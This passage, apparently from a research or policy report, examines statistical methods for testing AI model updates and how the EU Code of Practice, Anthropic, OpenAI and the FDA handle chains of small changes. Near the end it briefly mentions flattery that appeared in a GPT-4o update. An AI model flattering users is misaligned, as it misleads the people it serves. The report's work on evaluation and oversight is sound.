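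The guarantee is that the average loss, which penalizes wrong predictions and abstentions, stays below the penalty for abstaining plus a margin. This limit can be loose. In Feng's simulations, the penalty for abstaining equalled the first model's expected loss and the margin was 60% of that penalty, so the guarantee allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times the first model's.

The method did better than this in practice. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while Feng's method kept the average loss around 0.08. Approving every retrained model gave a lower loss, 0.075, but Feng considers that too risky. The guarantee covers the average performance of the whole service, so it can't show that any particular version matches a reference.

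### Reusing the same test items

The policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon test proposals on newly collected patient data, whereas AI developers usually reuse a benchmark. Keeping the benchmark's items secret does not make it equivalent to new data, because the developer still learns something about the items from the results, and the results influence what the developer builds next.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme scenario in which a developer started with the best possible model and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, continuing in any direction that was approved. Each test used a 10% significance level with no correction for reusing the data, and at least one inferior version was approved in 75% of runs. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case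 above a random negative one. The tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

One remedy is to tell the developer less. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a scoring method for machine learning competitions that works as follows:

1. Score each submission on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
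3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With steps of 5 points, a participant can see only about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%. The feedback can therefore take relatively few forms, which limits how closely the participant can fit a model to the hidden items.

The guarantee is still weak at realistic sample sizes. By Blum and Hardt's formula, the published best score after 50 submissions is within about 15 points of the true best with 95% confidence, given 10,000 test items and 5-point steps. If the participant had fixed all 50 models in advance, ordinary scores would all be within about 2 points of the truth. The 15-point figure is a worst-case bound, and typical results may be much better. In a real competition that Blum and Hardt examined, ordinary scoring caused little overfitting, and the Ladder produced a very similar ranking.

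*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) shows that participants can still exploit the published best score. It proposes publishing an estimate based on a random resample of the items instead. Neither method can certify that an update is not much worse, because a submission that does not improve gets no score of its own.

In the approval procedure of Feng, Pennello and colleagues, the developer learns only whether each update passed. The error budget must still cover every path the developer might have taken. For 15 updates, there are 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible tests, so dividing a 10% budget equally would leave about 0.0003% for each.

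Their methods make better use of the budget by passing an approved update's share on to later tests and by allowing for the similarity between successive models, which makes their errors less independent. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, dividing the budget equally led to two approvals on average, and passing on the shares of approved updates raised this to 4.5. The best method, which also required the developer to describe an update plan in advance, approved 5.5. In the overfitting simulation, all the corrected methods kept the chance of approving an inferior version to 10%.

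Developers will dislike receiving only a pass or a fail, because they need to know which tasks went wrong. They can use one set of items to find faults and a separate, sealed set for approvals. The sealed set is just as important for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who tries many versions and keeps the lowest-scoring one may be choosing a version that scored low on those items by chance.

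### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

Ordinary tests require the developer to choose the number of items in advance. Checking the result after every 100 items and stopping as soon as the update passes would raise the false-pass rate above 5%. Several recent methods allow repeated checks by using *e-values*, measures of evidence against a hypothesis that average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

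An e-value works like a gambler's money in a game with fair odds. Suppose the hypothesis is that an update has lost 2 points or more. The gambler starts with £1 and bets on each randomly chosen item, multiplying the money by

1 + (x + 0.02)/6

where x is 1 for a gained item, −1 for a lost item and 0 for no flip. If the true loss is exactly 2 points, x averages −0.02, so the money neither grows nor shrinks on average. The chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every item and approve the update if the money reaches £20, with a false-pass rate of at most 5%.

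If the update has changed nothing and 12% of items flip, the money reaches £20 within about 1,400 items half the time and within about 2,600 items 80% of the time. A fixed-size test needs 1,855 items for the same 80% power. The sequential test often finishes sooner, but the developer needs more items in reserve.

Koobs and Koning extend the idea to equivalence. Their TOST-E procedure calculates one e-value against the hypothesis that the update is too much worse and another against the hypothesis that it is too much better, then uses the smaller. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains how to obtain a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one per check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true difference. A developer could publish the current interval while testing continues.

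Other methods choose items as they go. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) updates its e-values after each question and adjusts the probabilities for choosing the next one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose tests and stop however they like while still limiting false positives. This freedom suits a search for dangerous behaviour, but hand-picked difficult cases do not by themselves show how often the model succeeds at ordinary tasks.

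E-values let a developer safely stop a single comparison early, but they don't remove the bias that arises when the developer designs the next update around results on the same items. The developer still needs either new items or restricted feedback, as well as an error budget for the whole series.

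## What AI rules and developers' policies require before earlier tests may be reused

Rules on reusing earlier tests rarely name a statistical test, but each has to specify which model the new version must match, how large a difference is acceptable, what evidence the developer needs, and whether a version accepted as similar can become the reference for the next. A chain of such comparisons can form only if the rule allows accepted versions to become references.

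### The EU Code's reference model

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers testing, lists four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

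Before releasing a model, a developer must identify its risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they aren't. The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Some duties are lighter if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. Each risk is compared separately.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

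1. It has completed the full assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its report. Alternatively, it was on the market before the chapter's publication.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

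The alternative in the first condition allows a model released in June 2025 to serve as the reference even if nobody fully tested it for the risk in question. This should matter less over time, since a new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 is unlikely to be among the most capable.

A model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three further conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
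2. On light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. There are no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

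The benchmark condition limits increases in dangerous capabilities, so a weaker model passes. It also limits increases in general capabilities, which excludes most updates meant to make a model noticeably better. The status is therefore more useful for compressed models, cheaper variants and small fixes.

### What the developer no longer has to do

A model with this status is exempt from several duties that the European Commission otherwise expects developers to meet:

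- The developer need not have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk.
- It need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk.
- If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer need not update its report every six months.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.

The developer must still assess the model and explain to the AI Office why both the model and its reference qualify. The status therefore mainly removes outside scrutiny. The developer's own comparison then matters more, because fewer people can find a mistake in it.

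### How large is a negligible margin of error?

"Margin of error" might refer to sampling error, so that a higher score counts as equal if chance could explain the increase. This would be a test for a difference, so a small sample would make it easier to pass. On 200 tasks with a flip rate of 10%, the 90% interval would extend 3.7 points in each direction, which is not negligible. Reducing that to half a point in each direction would take about 10,800 tasks.

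The phrase might instead mean the largest true gain the rule tolerates. The developer would then need a one-sided test that rules out any larger gain. With a tolerance of 1 point and a flip rate of 12%, that test needs about 7,420 items for 80% power. This interpretation fits the required safety margin better, because uncertainty then counts against the developer. The chapter gives no number under either interpretation, so the developer chooses the margin.

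Some tolerance is necessary because the condition applies to every benchmark. Suppose a developer runs ten independent benchmarks of 200 items each, again with a flip rate of 10%. If the update has not changed the model's capabilities, the chance that the updated model scores at or below the reference model on all ten is less than 1%.

The benchmarks must also meet the Code's general standards for evaluations, which include "internal validity". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists ways to demonstrate this, such as using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power. These are examples rather than requirements, but a regulator could still cite them against a developer whose benchmark was too small to detect a worrying gain in capability. The examples do not include equivalence tests or item-by-item comparisons.

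### Does the Code permit chains?

Suppose a developer fully assesses version 0 and accepts version 1 as similarly safe. The Code doesn't directly address whether version 1 can then be the reference for version 2.

Version 1 can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment or predates the chapter. Elsewhere, the European Commission refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for models accepted by comparison, which suggests that these models have completed only a reduced assessment and cannot serve as references. But a developer could argue that version 1 completed everything the rules required, since the rules themselves exempt it from outside evaluation.

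The stricter interpretation seems better. The chapter says its provisions should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a chain of small gains would defeat that purpose. However, the text does not expressly forbid a chain or limit the total gain across several comparisons. In the earlier example of a model whose success rate on cyberattack tasks rose by 1.5 points per update, a developer might dismiss each gain as minor until the seventh update crossed the 20% threshold.

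A chain of comparisons would also weaken the Code's rule for a reference model that turns out to be unsafe. The rule gives the developer six months to find another reference for the models that relied on the unsafe one, or to complete the duties it had skipped for those models. If version 0 loses its status, this deadline clearly applies to version 1, but it would apply to version 2 only once the developer accepted that version 1 was no longer a safe reference either. The Commission could avoid both problems by stating that a model accepted by comparison cannot be a reference.

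### Small updates to a model already on the market

Many updates will never go through this comparison, because the developer can treat them as changes to a model it has already assessed. The developer must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Such grounds include further training, new tools or more computation per answer that materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release.

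The natural comparison is with the model described in the latest report, so several small changes since that report should count together. The Code doesn't state this explicitly, and "materially" has no numerical definition. A developer that checked only whether the latest update was material could miss the cumulative effect of several updates.

The six-monthly report on a developer's most capable models gives some protection, because it is due whether or not a test has detected a change. But the exemption for similarly safe models removes this protection from the versions most likely to form a chain.

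A developer can also reuse old results from one report in the next, because it need not repeat parts of an assessment that are "still appropriate". Suppose it tests version 0 for knowledge of biological weapons and reuses the results for versions 1 and 2. If it checks only whether the latest update affected that knowledge, it relies on a chain of comparisons, even without using the special status. It should instead compare each new version with version 0, the one it tested.

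### Anthropic's trigger for a new analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective from July) requires a new risk analysis when the company publicly releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment, and the automation of research.

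This wording gives partial protection against chains of small changes. Suppose Anthropic has published an analysis of a model that scores 50% on some test, then releases versions that score 52%, 54% and 56% without analysing them. Anthropic must still compare each version with the 50% model, because releasing a version does not make it a reference.

Publishing an analysis of a new version, however, can make that version the reference for later comparisons. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, is enough, and the policy does not specify which tests it must report for this purpose. The 52% version could therefore become the new reference even if its card argued only that it closely resembled the 50% version.

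The policy gives no number for "significantly more capable" either, and Anthropic has to publish an analysis only when it decides that a model meets that description. A developer whose tests were too small to reveal a gain would have to publish fewer analyses.

Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models, whether or not it has noticed a change. It expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. Similarity is not transitive, so two models in a group may still differ clearly. The analysis should therefore cover the group's most capable model for each risk.

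Earlier versions of the policy were more explicit about accumulated change. From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for more efficient methods) or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. If each new model used 1.5 times as much effective compute as the last, the fourth would reach about five times the original and trigger an assessment, but comparing each model only with its predecessor would never trigger one. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

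Anthropic's August 2025 addendum to the system card for Claude Opus 4.1 shows how a developer can use such a rule to rely on earlier tests. Anthropic argued that the policy required no further testing because Opus 4.1 had reached neither limit relative to Claude Opus 4, the last model to undergo the comprehensive assessment. It ran safety evaluations anyway. Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 with the right model, but both limits measure what went into a model rather than what it can do, so they could miss a dangerous skill that appeared after a small amount of training.

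Anthropic has also used a named model as a fixed reference. Its history of the policy describes a commitment to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" (Anthropic, 2026). A series of small improvements on Claude Opus 4.5 would eventually trigger this commitment, even if each version was very similar to the last. However, the word "clearly" leaves room for judgement.

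### OpenAI's fixed thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High level if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Models are mainly tested against these levels, which does not require a reference model. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

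Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same month to explain how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI runs automated tests before releasing a covered model. Preset scores on these tests indicate that the model may have reached a new level. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

Small gains cannot add up unnoticed if every version is adequately tested against a fixed threshold. If the threshold is a 20% success rate and the upper end of the 90% interval must stay below it, a model may complete at most 31 of 200 tasks (15.5%), or 180 of 1,000 (18%).

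OpenAI has rightly treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

OpenAI also treats one round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may reveal more capability. A confidence interval covers only chance variation in the tests, so the developer needs to add a margin for techniques it has not tried.

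This approach protects only against changes in versions that are tested. Under OpenAI's 2025 review process, someone first had to decide whether an update was potentially a frontier model.

### How the FDA counts changes to medical software

US rules for medical devices deal with accumulated change more directly. Many devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. The manufacturer may later change the device without a new submission if the changes could not significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

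Under FDA guidance from 2017, manufacturers should compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. If software has had four small updates since clearance, the manufacturer should judge the fifth by the combined effect of all five. The EU Code implies the same rule but does not state it.

Under a 2022 law, the FDA can also approve changes in advance. For software that uses AI, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking permission for each one. The plan must include the criteria each update has to meet, so the manufacturer cannot choose a convenient margin after seeing the results.

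Under the same law, if another device seeks clearance by comparison with software updated under a plan, the FDA compares it with the version from before those updates. This prevents one kind of chain, but chains can still form between clearances, because a device cleared by comparison can be the reference for the next device. Critics call the resulting decline "predicate creep" because the reference device is known as the predicate. Among the policies that Feng and colleagues simulated, the FDA's rule works like Baseline between clearances and like Reset at each new clearance.

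### The rules side by side

| Rule | Reference | Tolerated difference | Evidence required | Can a version accepted as similar become the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, similarly safe models | A safe reference model | A "negligible" or minor gain | Light-weight benchmarks and the developer's judgement | Unclear |
| EU Code, changes to an assessed model | The model in the latest report | Anything not "material" | Monitoring and lighter tests | Not without a new report |
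| Anthropic | All publicly analysed models | Anything not "significantly more capable" | Anthropic's own determination | Yes, if Anthropic publishes an analysis |
| OpenAI | None, because thresholds are fixed | Any gain that stays below the next threshold | Automated tests and expert judgement | Not applicable |
| FDA, changes after clearance | The latest cleared version | No significant effect on safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer's assessment of all changes together | Only after a new clearance |

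None of these rules sets a general numerical margin, understandably, because a 2-point gain means different things on different tests. Each developer could still be required to publish its own margin before testing. The fixed thresholds are the easiest to combine with sound statistics, because the developer only has to show that the upper end of an interval is below a known level. The standard "significantly more capable" is the hardest to check, because outsiders don't know how large a gain would count.

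### The case for and against light checks

Full assessments are slow. The European Commission suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods. GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year, which at that pace would require at least 100 business days of testing. Long delays can also cause harm, for instance when an update fixes a safety problem. Many changes, such as fixing a typo in a system prompt, are very unlikely to create a dangerous ability.

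Testing frequently can also make the tests worse. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and found that the delay had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI argues that frequent releases require quick tests, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests are still reliable.

The main argument against light checks is that they work best for changes the developer already understands. Two of the EU Code's three conditions for similar models depend on what the developer knows or can reasonably foresee. But updates can have unexpected effects, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, and light benchmarks would probably miss an unexpected change in a dangerous capability they did not cover.

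Developers also have reasons to prefer the conclusion that nothing important has changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, one justification for rewriting Anthropic's policy was that the old version discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require costly safeguards or a pause. Meeting the current trigger for a new analysis is less burdensome, so this incentive is probably weaker, but the company still decides for itself whether a model meets it.

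These arguments concern how much testing each update needs, not which earlier version it should be compared with. If the developer has kept the answers of the last fully assessed version, a light check against that version takes little more time or money than one against the previous version. Speed and cost can therefore justify a short test, but they are a poor reason to allow a chain of checks in which each version is compared only with the one before it. With a full evaluation every six months, the light checks would have to cover two or three major updates at GPT-4o's pace.
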